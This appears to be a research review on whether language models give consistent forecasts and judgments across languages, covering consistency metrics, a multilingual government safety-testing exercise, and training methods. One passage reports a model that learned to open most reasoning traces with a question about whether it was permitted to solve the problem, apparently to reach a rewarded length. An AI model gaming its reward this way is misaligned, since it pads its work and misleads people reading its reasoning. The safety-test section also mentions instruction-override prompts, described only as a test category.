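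Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a measure on this idea. At fixed prices the bettor could repeat the trade forever, so they assume that each trade moves the price. Moving it from *q* to *p* earns ln *p* − ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) − ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. To guarantee the largest profit, the bettor moves both prices to the value whose log-odds are the average of the two forecasts' log-odds, which is about 0.348 here. For forecasts *a* and *b*, the guaranteed profit is

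*V* = −2 ln(√(*ab*) + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)))

This gives 0.011 for forecasts of 0.30 and 0.40, and 0.057 for 0.01 and 0.11. As with log-odds, a ten-point gap counts for more near 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues call a pair inconsistent when *V* is at least 0.01, roughly the value for forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60, so the English and Japanese forecasts narrowly count as inconsistent.

They applied the measure to ten logical rules, using English questions. One rule is that two wordings of the same question should get the same probability. A translation is another wording, so the formula needs no change, and it extends to any number of languages:

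*V* = −*n* ln((∏*pᵢ*)^(1/*n*) + (∏(1 − *pᵢ*))^(1/*n*))

where *n* is the number of languages and *pᵢ* is the forecast in each. Other rules can also work across languages. For example, the English probability that the bank will raise its rate and the Japanese probability that it won't should add up to 1.

A check across languages needs a comparison with English paraphrases, because a model can also be inconsistent when a question is reworded in English. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the paraphrase check on 56 percent of questions from prediction sites and 53 percent of questions based on news articles. If a model failed on 55 percent of English–Japanese pairs, the failures might therefore have nothing to do with Japanese.

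Checking one rule at a time can miss inconsistencies that involve several questions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) looks for the best set of bets across all of a model's forecasts at once. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Suppose a model's forecast in English is a 30 percent chance of a rate rise, its forecast in Japanese is a 55 percent chance of no change, and its forecast in Arabic is a 5 percent chance of a cut. None of these forecasts looks wrong alone, and no question appears in two languages. But exactly one of the three outcomes must happen, so if contracts paying 1 for each outcome were priced at the model's forecasts, a bettor could buy all three for 0.90 and receive 1.

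Andrews and Sarkar divide the guaranteed profit by the total number of contracts traded, which gives 0.10/3 ≈ 0.033 in this example. To make the forecasts coherent, at least one must change by at least this much, and none needs to change by more. Here, raising each probability by about 0.033 would make them add up to 1.

In one test on stock returns, conducted entirely in English, 15 models each gave probabilities for 14 overlapping events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Randomness explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, since 95 percent of its answers were identical in all five runs.

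In the same study, asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated the inconsistency, so a test that puts both languages in one conversation could hide a real gap between them. Adding irrelevant remarks such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" increased inconsistency, in some cases about tenfold. Small differences in tone between translations might have a similar effect.

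### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues compared models' inconsistency with their Brier scores on 242 resolved questions from prediction sites and 1,000 generated from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means that more inconsistent models made less accurate forecasts.

| Rule | Correlation, prediction sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
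| The chances of A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well, but the paraphrase rule, the closest to a translation check, did so only on the first set. Some of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to be better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the correlations for the ten rules combined. The study covered only a few models, all from 2024.

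Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship among newer models, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between inconsistency and Brier score. However, the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 differences between pairs of models were distinguishable from chance. Some of the models may also have seen the stock returns in training.

These correlations compare models with each other, so they don't show that making one model more consistent improves its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini by asking it related questions and adjusting its forecasts to remove the arbitrage. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. A model that answered 50 percent to every question would pass all the paraphrase and translation checks, but its forecasts would be useless.

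Consistency checks are most useful for finding questions that need a closer look, especially when the outcome is decades away.

### The joint test by government institutes

Government AI safety institutes have faced many of these practical problems in a joint test of models' safety across languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which ran until February 2025. Participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

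The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override the models' instructions. A language model and human annotators judged whether each response was acceptable. Responses in other languages were usually somewhat less safe than those in English, but every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English.

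Accurate translation did not always preserve what a prompt was meant to test. One prompt tested whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotator judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request no longer involved infringement. The translators also had to leave personal names in their original form, which mixed English names into Farsi and other scripts. An accurately translated forecasting question can also change meaning if, for example, "the government" means the cabinet in one country and the whole state in another.

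The models often replied in the wrong language. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42 percent in Mandarin. A comparison that treated these as Cantonese answers would be badly wrong.

The automated grader disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 percent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. In one set of 400 Japanese responses from one model, humans found 81 unacceptable, and the grader missed 40 of them. It often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. Graders also tend to give higher scores in some languages. The human verdicts weren't fully independent, because annotators could see the grader's verdict. Korean reviewers also sometimes changed their minds when they looked at a response again.

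A later exercise fixed some of these problems. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, tested two AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages. They used two graders and kept the graders' verdicts separate from the annotators' worksheets. The verdicts still differed from those of humans 15 to 36 percent of the time for one grader and 23 to 41 percent for the other, depending on the language. Translation was also harder because the agents used software tools. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, and the agent would look less capable in that language.

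Both exercises based their main results on a single run. In the later one, from July 2025, each agent had 156 tasks per language, so a two-percentage-point difference in the pass rate was about three tasks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no joint exercise published since then.

In both exercises, the institutes did not ask for probabilities or control the language in which the models reasoned. A joint test of forecasts would be easier to grade, because software can compare two percentages without anyone having to interpret a response. The institutes would still need bilingual people to check that the questions matched across languages.

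## Can models be trained to judge alike in every language?

Training can make a model's answers to factual and mathematical questions agree more across languages, and it often makes them more accurate too. One method published in 2026 adjusts the probabilities a model gives to a list of possible answers, and another rewards a model for reaching the same answer in different languages. Nobody appears to have tried such training on forecasts. A simpler option is to have the model always reason in the same language, which removes one source of disagreement but leaves the others.

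### Direct consistency optimization

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, define consistency by comparing two ways of answering the same prompt. In the first, the model answers an English prompt directly. In the second, the prompt is translated into Japanese, the model answers in Japanese, and the answers are translated back into English. The model is consistent if each answer is nearly as likely one way as the other, and if the same is true starting from Japanese.

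The definition allows one distribution to be sharper than the other, meaning more concentrated on its most likely answers. Otherwise, differences in phrasing would count as disagreements. For example, Gemma3-12B gives "Paris." a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is", but only 0.13 after the German equivalent.

The training objective balances consistency against staying close to the original model. For a given prompt, let *p*(*y*) be the original model's probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) the probability of reaching *y* by the round trip, and *q*(*y*) the probability after training. Training minimises

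Σ *q*(*y*) ln(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) − β Σ *q*(*y*) ln *r*(*y*)

The first sum is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The second sum rewards answers that are likely by the round trip, and β sets the weight of that reward. Without the penalty, the model would do best by always giving the one answer that the round trip makes most likely. With it, the best solution is

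*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × *r*(*y*)^β / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is close to zero, the model hardly changes.

To find this solution, Liu and colleagues calculate ln *p*(*y*) + β ln *r*(*y*) from the original model and train the new model's raw scores to match it. Unlike trial and error, this method, called direct consistency optimization (DCO), doesn't require generating new answers at every step of training. It requires the same questions and candidate answers in both languages, but nobody has to mark which answers are correct.

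Liu and colleagues tested DCO on nine open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of questions covering 26 languages in total. They measured consistency by how similarly a model ranks the candidate answers in two languages, on a scale where 100 means identical rankings. The table shows the results of training five models jointly in 12 languages on a translated version of the general knowledge test MMLU. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained the models to prefer the correct answer to a wrong one, and then applied DCO to the resulting models.

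| Model | Consistency before | DCO | Correct answers | Correct answers, then DCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 | +10.6 | +12.3 | +13.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 73.6 | +6.5 | +6.5 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 | +2.7 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 72.2 | +5.3 | +1.3 | +3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 60.9 | +9.4 | +10.1 | +13.8 |

For four of the five models, training on correct answers and then applying DCO gave the most consistent results. DCO alone raised accuracy in languages other than English by 0.5 to 9.6 percentage points. Training on correct answers raised it more for every model, by 2.5 to 13.9 points.

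DCO can improve accuracy without using the right answers because multiplying the probabilities favours the language in which the model is more confident. Qwen2.5-14B usually concentrated its probability on one option when it was right and spread it over several when it was wrong. If it is right in English and wrong in Thai, the English answer therefore tends to prevail. This works only where confidence is a good guide to accuracy, which is less often the case outside English.

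Developers can also choose which language moves more, by giving each language its own β. Liu and colleagues tried this with English and Swahili:

| Setting | Consistency | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | | |
| Equal weights | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English moves towards Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| Swahili moves towards English | 56.6 | about the same | +4.2 |

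The most consistent model was also the one that lost the most accuracy in English.

### Does the training carry over to new questions?

DCO works best on questions that resemble the training questions. Still, after training on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics, Qwen2.5-14B became about 11 points more consistent on other subjects, including anatomy and college mathematics, though all these questions came from the same multiple-choice test.

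*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared DCO with three other methods on smaller models. Three of the researchers had also worked on DCO. DCO improved consistency for every model and every set of questions, by 6 to 20 points. One other method also improved consistency in every case, but never by more than 2.4 points. However, training on incomplete sentences, such as "The capital of Italy is", produced almost no improvement on the multiple-choice knowledge test. Training on multiple-choice questions about common sense improved consistency on that test by 4 to 7 points, which was less than the improvement from training on the test's own kind of question.

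DCO may also fail to help when a model has to answer without a list of options. In *PolyFact*, Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained two models on multiple-choice questions about facts in 12 languages, then asked them factual questions without giving options. DCO improved accuracy on these open-ended questions by 6.3 points for OLMo-2, a model trained mainly on English, but reduced it by 0.6 points for the more multilingual Qwen2.5. A model that has learned to rank four capital cities the same way in every language may therefore be no more consistent across languages when a user asks for a probability.

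### What DCO would do to a probability

The DCO formula has an awkward effect if we apply it to a forecast. Suppose a model answers yes or no to whether the Bank of Japan will raise its rate, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 in English and 0.40 in Japanese. With β = 1 and perfect translation, both move to

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 0.22

The model now gives the same forecast in both languages, but it is lower than either original forecast. Multiplying the probabilities treats the answers as two independent pieces of evidence that a rate rise is unlikely, although both come from one model and may rest on the same information. Taking the square root of each probability before multiplying would give 0.35, which is between the two original forecasts.

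Unequal weights can be worse. With β = 0.1 for English and 10 for Swahili, the formula would give a probability of 0.29 in English and about 0.0001 in Swahili. These still count as consistent under Liu and colleagues' definition, because one distribution is a sharper version of the other. That definition makes sense for a question like "What is the capital of France?", where only the order of the answers matters, but someone using the probability as a forecast needs it to be the same in both languages.

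The problem is smaller if the model writes its forecast as a percentage. The candidate answers are then "30%", "35%" and so on, and multiplying their probabilities across the two languages favours percentages that the model is likely to write in both. If it usually writes 30% or 35% in English and 35% or 40% in Japanese, DCO would move its answers in both languages towards 35%.

### Cross-lingual self-consistency

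DCO needs a list of candidate answers, so it doesn't easily suit problems that a model solves by reasoning at length. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and is trained to make the better-rewarded ones more likely. They gave Qwen2.5 models 1,000 school mathematics questions in English and had each model translate them. Each model then wrote 32 solutions to every question in each language.

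The reward for a solution with the final answer *y* is ln *t*(*y*), where *t*(*y*) is the share of solutions in a target group that have the same final answer. Elhady and colleagues compared three target groups: solutions in the solution's own language, in English, and in all languages pooled.

In this invented example, the right answer is 18. In English, 90 percent of the solutions give 18 and 10 percent give 20. In Swahili, 30 percent give 18, 50 percent give 20 and 20 percent give 25. The table shows the reward for a Swahili solution, and rewards closer to zero are better.

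| Final answer in Swahili | Target: Swahili | Target: English | Target: both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −1.20 | −0.11 | −0.51 |
| 20 | −0.69 | −2.30 | −1.20 |
| 25 | −1.61 | −4.61 | −2.30 |

When Swahili is its own target, training reinforces the wrong answer, 20, because it is the most common Swahili answer. The other two targets favour 18. No English solution gives 25, so that answer's reward under the English target would be minus infinity, but Elhady and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum share of 0.01.

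They tested the trained models on MGSM, the set of translated school mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy across languages.

| Target | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| Same language | 38.7% | 48.8% |
| English | 40.4% | 61.0% |
| All languages pooled | 40.9% | 59.6% |

Most of the benefit for the larger model came from comparing answers across languages. English was a slightly better target than the pool for that model, which had been at least 18 points more accurate in English than in any other language. Elhady and colleagues still prefer the pool because English won't always be a model's strongest language. Training a 14-billion-parameter version on the pooled target raised its accuracy from 55.2 to 76.9 percent.

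Some of this gain may reflect an artificially low starting score rather than better reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B started at 49.2 percent in Chinese, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 83.6 percent for the same model in Chinese on GSM8K, the source of MGSM's problems. The prompt or the way the software read the answers may partly explain the low score. The method also did not help in every language, as the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in Swahili fell from 19.8 to 17.6 percent.

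The reward would need changes to work for forecasts. It counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly, so 30 and 31 percent would be as different as 30 and 90 percent. It also pushes the model towards the most common answer in the target group. This is useful when a problem has one solution, but a model that answered "yes" to a forecasting question in 70 percent of its runs would learn to answer "yes" every time. A version for forecasts could ask for a percentage and reward closeness to the group's average.

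### Fixing the reasoning language

A developer can have a model reason in one language, whatever the question's language, instead of training it to give consistent answers across languages. This should remove the effect of the reasoning language but not the effect of the input language. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, changing only the story's language flipped about a sixth of moral verdicts.

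The developer's choice of reasoning language may matter more than how closely the answers then agree. In Touchent's nuclear game, making the model always reason in English, or always in Japanese, narrowed the gap between its answers to English and Japanese prompts. But the model launched far more often when it reasoned in English, so the choice of language largely determines the advice.

English is the obvious language for models to reason in if the goal is accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues inserted reasoning originally written in Swahili or Telugu into prompts in other languages, models usually answered more accurately if the reasoning had first been translated into English. But a model may mistranslate the question before it starts reasoning, as Saji and colleagues found, and users who don't read English can't check the reasoning.

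*When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found that making a model reason in another language usually lowers its accuracy. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, show how this can happen in reinforcement learning. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems in German or Chinese, rewarding correct answers, and tested it in six languages. The last column shows how often the model, when given problems in its training language, answered in that language.

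| Training | Average accuracy | Kept to the training language |
|---|---|---|
| German problems | 61.4% | 0% |
| German, with an instruction to use the question's language | 60.5% | 0% |
| German, with the instruction and a reward for obeying it | 52.0% | 99.9% |
| Chinese problems | 61.3% | 0% |
| Chinese, with the instruction | 53.7% | 99.6% |

When their reasoning language was unconstrained, both models stopped reasoning in the language they had trained in. The German model scored only a point lower with the instruction, but it didn't follow the instruction, so that result doesn't show that reasoning in German has little effect on the score. When a model did use the required language, its score fell by eight or nine points. Half the reward in the third row was for using the right language, so some of the drop may come from the smaller reward for solving the problem.

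More training can recover much of the loss. In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) translated about 2.5 million examples of reasoning into German, French, Italian and Spanish, and trained two models to imitate them. Imitation alone cut the larger model's average score in German from 59.9 to 42.6. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 60.7, with all the reasoning in German. Italian also ended up above its starting level for both models, but Spanish and French stayed below theirs, with the larger model's French score falling from 67.9 to 58.7 overall. The starting scores come from the original models reasoning in English, without the extra training. That training might have improved English reasoning too, so matching the original score doesn't prove that changing the language did no harm.

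Japanese was harder, and Jinnai got an 8-billion-parameter model to reason in it on every test only by starting from a version that had already received extra training on Japanese text. That version switched to Japanese within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, while the ordinary Qwen-3-8B still reasoned almost entirely in English after 15,000 steps. The Japanese-reasoning model was competitive on most English tests of coding, mathematics and science, but it fell behind on the Japanese versions of the mathematics and science tests. Jinnai suspects this is because most of the training problems were in English, even though it reasoned in Japanese.

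The training also led the model to open 85 percent of its reasoning traces with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. Jinnai thinks it learned this as an easy way to reach the minimum length that earned a reward. An analyst reading the Japanese trace could mistake the question for a real concern about the task.

### Choosing a language for each question

A model could also pick the language that suits the question. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in two steps. They first taught each model to reason in a requested language, using its own reasoning on 200 questions translated into 30 languages. The model then answered mathematics and cultural questions twice, reasoning once in English and once in another language. The researchers trained it on whichever attempt gave the better answer, discarding ties.

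This improved three Qwen3 models by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on school mathematics. On CulturalBench, a set of English questions about customs in 45 regions, the smallest model gained 1.9 points, the middle one 3.3 and the largest 0.7. Ye and colleagues argue that the advantage of reasoning in a culture's own language persists as models grow, because switching languages helped more often than it hurt at every size. But the largest model's overall gain was under one point on both cultural tests.

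This approach conflicts with consistency in one respect. The trained models switched to the question's language more often when they were weak in that language, as with Bengali, Swahili and Thai. A model could therefore reason about the same problem in English when the user writes in English and in Swahili when the user writes in Swahili. Ye and colleagues didn't reward the model for giving the same answer in both cases.

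Choosing the better language would also be harder for forecasts. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60 percent, and a model forecasts 70 percent when it reasons in English and 60 percent when it reasons in Japanese. The Japanese forecast is exactly right, but the English one gets the better Brier score whenever the event happens. A rule that chose the forecast with the better score on each question would therefore pick the worse forecast 60 percent of the time in this case. Researchers would need to compare the languages over many similar questions before training a model to prefer one.

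### Agreement is not accuracy

A model can become more consistent across languages while becoming less accurate. INCLINE, one of the methods Qi and colleagues tested, adjusts a model's internal state while it answers. In one test it made Aya-Expanse-8B 26.5 points more consistent but 27.2 points less accurate. The model had begun to give the same option letter for nearly every question, so its answers matched across languages but were right only about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance with four options.

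Another method, CALM, trains models to give the most common answer across languages, but this vote is unreliable. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the most common answer was correct only 39 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the model and the questions, partly because the vote included languages in which the models were weak.

Forecasts have the same problem. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.2 in two languages and 0.7 in a third, and the event happens. The Brier scores are 0.64, 0.64 and 0.09, an average of 0.46. If training pulls all three forecasts to their mean, 0.37, each scores 0.40. The average improves, but people who use the third language get a much worse forecast than before.

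The average would have improved even if the event had not happened. For forecasts *p*ᵢ in *n* languages, with mean *m* and outcome *o*,

(1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*)² = (*m* − *o*)² + (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *m*)²

The last term is the variance between languages, here 0.056. Moving every forecast to the mean removes that term whatever the outcome, so a better average score doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the event. A fairer test would compare the trained model with a simple average of the original model's forecasts, which requires no training.

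The languages could also agree on many forecasts other than the mean. The table shows some of them, assuming for the third row that DCO multiplies the probabilities from all three languages.

| Shared forecast | Value | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Most common forecast | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Product of the probabilities | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
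| Third language's forecast | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

All four are consistent, so rewarding consistency alone doesn't favor any of them. Comparing forecasts with outcomes over many questions can show which is most accurate. If forecasts in the third language are usually closer to what happens, perhaps because the press in that language covers the subject better, training should move forecasts in the other two towards them.

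A reward for forecasts should therefore include accuracy on questions that resolved after the model's original training. One possibility is

reward = −(average Brier score) − λ × (variance between languages)

where λ sets the extra weight on agreement. The Brier score already penalises some disagreement, as the formula above shows. The separate term is useful because researchers can also calculate it for questions that haven't resolved, including those about events decades away. The accuracy term keeps the model from earning a high reward by answering 50 percent to everything.

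Von Rad and colleagues tried a similar combination on factual questions. They gave the model 1 point for each language in which it chose the right option, deducted half a point for an answer that wasn't among the options, and added a bonus point if it was right in all 12 languages. The same wrong answer in every language earned nothing. This training increased the share of facts that Qwen2.5 got right in all 12 languages by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for DCO. But it improved the accuracy of free-form answers by 9.4 percentage points in the languages used for training and 8.2 in others, where DCO had almost no effect.

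### Moral verdicts and local customs

Some answers ought to differ between languages. Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to leave a tip after a restaurant meal, which is customary in the United States but not in Japan. A model trained too strongly for consistency might give Japanese users the American answer. Qi and colleagues found no general loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions about local facts, but they found some losses when models answered in their own words. The largest was 4.3 points, for Gemma3 in languages other than English. A forecasting question with a fixed event, deadline and source has the same answer in every language, so there is a stronger case for training models to give matching probabilities.

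No one has tested whether any of the methods described here makes moral verdicts agree across languages. The closest evidence on reasoning language comes from Jinnai, who asked the Japanese-reasoning model to judge everyday behaviour as right or wrong. On Japanese scenarios, it matched the human labels 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 88.3 percent for the model it was built from. On scenarios translated from English, the figures were 72.2 and 75.9 percent. Jinnai attributes the decline to training that concentrated on mathematics and coding, not to reasoning in Japanese.

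In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) trained models on 12,000 moral dilemmas that set honesty, justice and autonomy against one another, with translations into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese. Before training, two small Llama models tended to pick whichever option came first. Training removed that habit and raised their accuracy above 98 percent, but it was meant to teach a particular preference between values, not agreement across languages. Agarwal and Choudhury could also reverse the learned preference by adjusting the model's parameters. Moral dilemmas have no outcome to score answers against, so a developer who wanted the same verdict in every language would first have to decide which verdict that should be.

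## What should forecasters and policy analysts do?

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can choose which language to use, which documents to supply and what to do when two answers disagree. Nobody appears to have tested these choices on forecasts in more than one language, so advice about them is mostly inferred from arithmetic and from experiments on other tasks.

### When should the answers agree?

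If a model has the same evidence in English and Japanese, there is no good reason for it to put the chance that the Bank of Japan will raise its policy rate before July 2027 at 30% in English and 40% in Japanese. Different news articles could justify different forecasts, but an analyst who has all the articles still needs a single probability.

Differences in value judgments are harder to handle. Some people want a model to apply the same standards to everyone. When a government detains people without charge, as in one of Samway and colleagues' scenarios, the detainees' rights don't depend on whether an official describes the case in English or Chinese. If a model tolerates detention more in one language, an official could also choose the language that gives the answer they want.

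Others want models to respect local standards, because a supposedly universal standard may just be the one most common in English text. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) argue that agreement across languages is desirable when answers can be checked, but may be a distortion when judgments are rooted in a particular society. They warn that a model whose moral positions differ from the local population's could influence public opinion.

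However, asking in the local language doesn't reliably produce local values. Vicario and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini questions from two international surveys, in the languages that the surveys used in each country. The model rated how justifiable actions such as tax cheating or divorce are, from 1 to 10. Its answers varied with the language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On tax cheating, bribery and fare dodging, its answers were much stricter than the public's almost everywhere.

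A language is a poor guide to which society's standards apply. Mexico and Spain share a language but have different laws and customs, so analysts should state the standard they want, such as Mexican law, instead of leaving the model to infer it from the language.

### Splitting a policy question in two

Many policy questions combine a forecast with a value judgment. Suppose a minister asks whether the police should detain suspects after a threat to the power grid. The answer depends on how likely an attack is, how much detention would reduce that chance, and how much liberty is worth giving up for the reduction. The first two are forecasts, so the model's estimates should match across languages. The third is a value judgment the minister has to make and defend.

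For a financial example of the split, suppose a Japanese city has variable-rate debt. It can fix the rate now for ¥35 million, or wait and lose ¥100 million if the Bank of Japan raises its rate. As in the earlier flood example, fixing the rate saves money on average when the probability of a rise, *p*, is above the cost of acting divided by the loss *L* that it prevents, which is 35/100 = 0.35.

The analyst should ask the model for an estimate of *p*, not for advice on whether to fix the rate, because the city supplies the costs and decides how cautious to be. A council that can't afford a bad year might fix the rate at *p* = 0.25.

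Forecasts can't always be separated from value judgments. Deciding which harms to count is a value judgment, and forecasters have to define a word like "attack" before they can estimate the chance of one. Some forecasts can also never be checked, because if the police detain the suspects, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.

### How much does a ten-point gap matter?

Models' forecasts are now good enough that people have reason to act on them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

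The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. That comparison is less certain because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate.

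A high rank in these comparisons doesn't show that a system would give the same forecasts in Japanese. As models' other errors shrink, a consistent shift between languages will make up more of the remaining error, and more people will act on forecasts that contain it.

A gap of ten percentage points between two forecasts makes little difference to the Brier score. If the forecasts put the chance of a Bank of Japan rate rise at 0.30 and 0.40, replacing both with their mean improves the average score by only 0.0025, the variance between them, whether or not the bank raises its rate.

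But if the city's rule is to act at 0.35, it waits under the English forecast and fixes its rate under the Japanese one. If an organisation's thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a ten-point gap between forecasts would reverse one decision in ten.

Opposite advice isn't always costly. If the true chance of a rate rise is 0.40, waiting costs ¥40 million on average and fixing the rate costs ¥35 million, so a city that relies on the English forecast loses an average of ¥5 million. If the true chance is 0.30, a city that relies on the Japanese forecast loses the same amount. In general, a wrong decision costs *L* × |*p* − *t*| on average, where *L* is the potential loss, *p* is the true probability and *t* is the decision threshold. This cost is small when *p* is close to *t*, unless *L* is very large.

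The Brier score is most misleading for rare disasters. Suppose a model gives a disaster that would cost $10 billion a 1 percent chance in English and a 3 percent chance in Arabic. Averaging the two forecasts would improve the Brier score by only 0.0001. But the expected loss is $100 million under the English forecast and $300 million under the Arabic one, so a $200 million programme that would prevent the disaster is worthwhile only under the Arabic forecast.

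### Using one documented language

The simplest policy is to choose one language for both the question and the reasoning, and write the choice down. Offices in different countries can then compare results without wondering whether the prompt language caused any differences.

English is a reasonable default. On factual questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* reports better accuracy, calibration and Brier scores in English than in German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese or Hindi. This has not been tested for forecasts.

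Having the model always reason in one language makes its results comparable but can hide a bias, because nobody sees the answers it would have given in another language. In Touchent's nuclear game, always reasoning in English would have made the advice more consistent and more aggressive. Questions written in other languages also need a translation, which someone has to check.

An English-only policy can also restrict the evidence. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a forecasting system that draws on a multilingual news archive but keeps only the English articles, because leading models handle English best. That may be a good reason to have the model reason in English, but analysts could translate the other articles instead of discarding them.

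### Averaging over languages

The evidence for combining languages comes mostly from questions with known answers. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (2025), the small model Gemma2-9B answered school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The most common answer across languages was right 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 88.0 percent for a vote among ten English attempts, though including some languages made the multilingual vote less accurate.

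*Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) found that voting among answers in different languages roughly matched or beat voting among answers to repeated or reworded English prompts when the researchers used the best combination of languages, but did worse with a random combination. An analyst can't know which languages are best for forecasting until many questions have resolved.

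Analysts can use less compute by putting several translations of a question in one prompt. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports that adding five translations improved factual answers by a relative 8 to 13 percent for Gemini and GPT models. But this method produces only one answer, so the analyst can't see whether the answer would change with the language.

The average of two forecasts can still be worse than the better forecast alone. Let *e* and *j* be the typical sizes (root mean squares) of the errors in English and Japanese, measured against the true probabilities, and ρ the correlation between the errors. If the errors in each language average zero, the mean squared error of the combined forecast is (*e*² + *j*² + 2ρ*ej*)/4. This is lower than the English figure, *e*², only if

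*j*/*e* < √(ρ² + 3) − ρ

Averaging the English and Japanese forecasts helps even if the Japanese errors are up to 73 percent larger, provided the two sets of errors are unrelated. If their correlation is 0.9, the Japanese errors can be only about 5 percent larger. Two forecasts from the same model probably share many of their errors, so adding a language in which the model is clearly weaker is likely to make the forecast worse. Wilson's results show that weaker forecasters can make a group less accurate. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, while the ten best bots trailed by 0.26.

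Analysts should also choose the averaging method before they see the forecasts. The ordinary mean of 0.30 and 0.40 is 0.35, which meets the threshold, so the city would fix its rate. Averaging the log-odds gives about 0.348, so it would wait. When the result is this close to the threshold, the city should treat the two options as about equally good and decide on other grounds.

None of this justifies averaging value judgments across languages. If a model approves of detention when reasoning in Chinese but rejects it in English, a halfway position isn't more accurate, because there is no outcome to check it against.

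### Using disagreement as a warning

Analysts can compare a model's forecasts across languages to decide which ones to examine more closely. A gap between languages deserves attention if it is larger than the gap between two English wordings of the same question, and especially if the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of a decision threshold. The analyst can then check the translation, the deadline and the facts the model relied on in each language.

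It is unknown whether forecasts that differ across languages are less accurate. Paleka and colleagues' English test compared models with one another, so it doesn't show that the forecasts with the largest gaps are the most likely to be wrong.

Getting the same answer in two languages isn't much reassurance, because the model may have reasoned in English both times or relied on the same mistaken article. Analysts should still do their usual checks when the answers agree, and look again when they differ.

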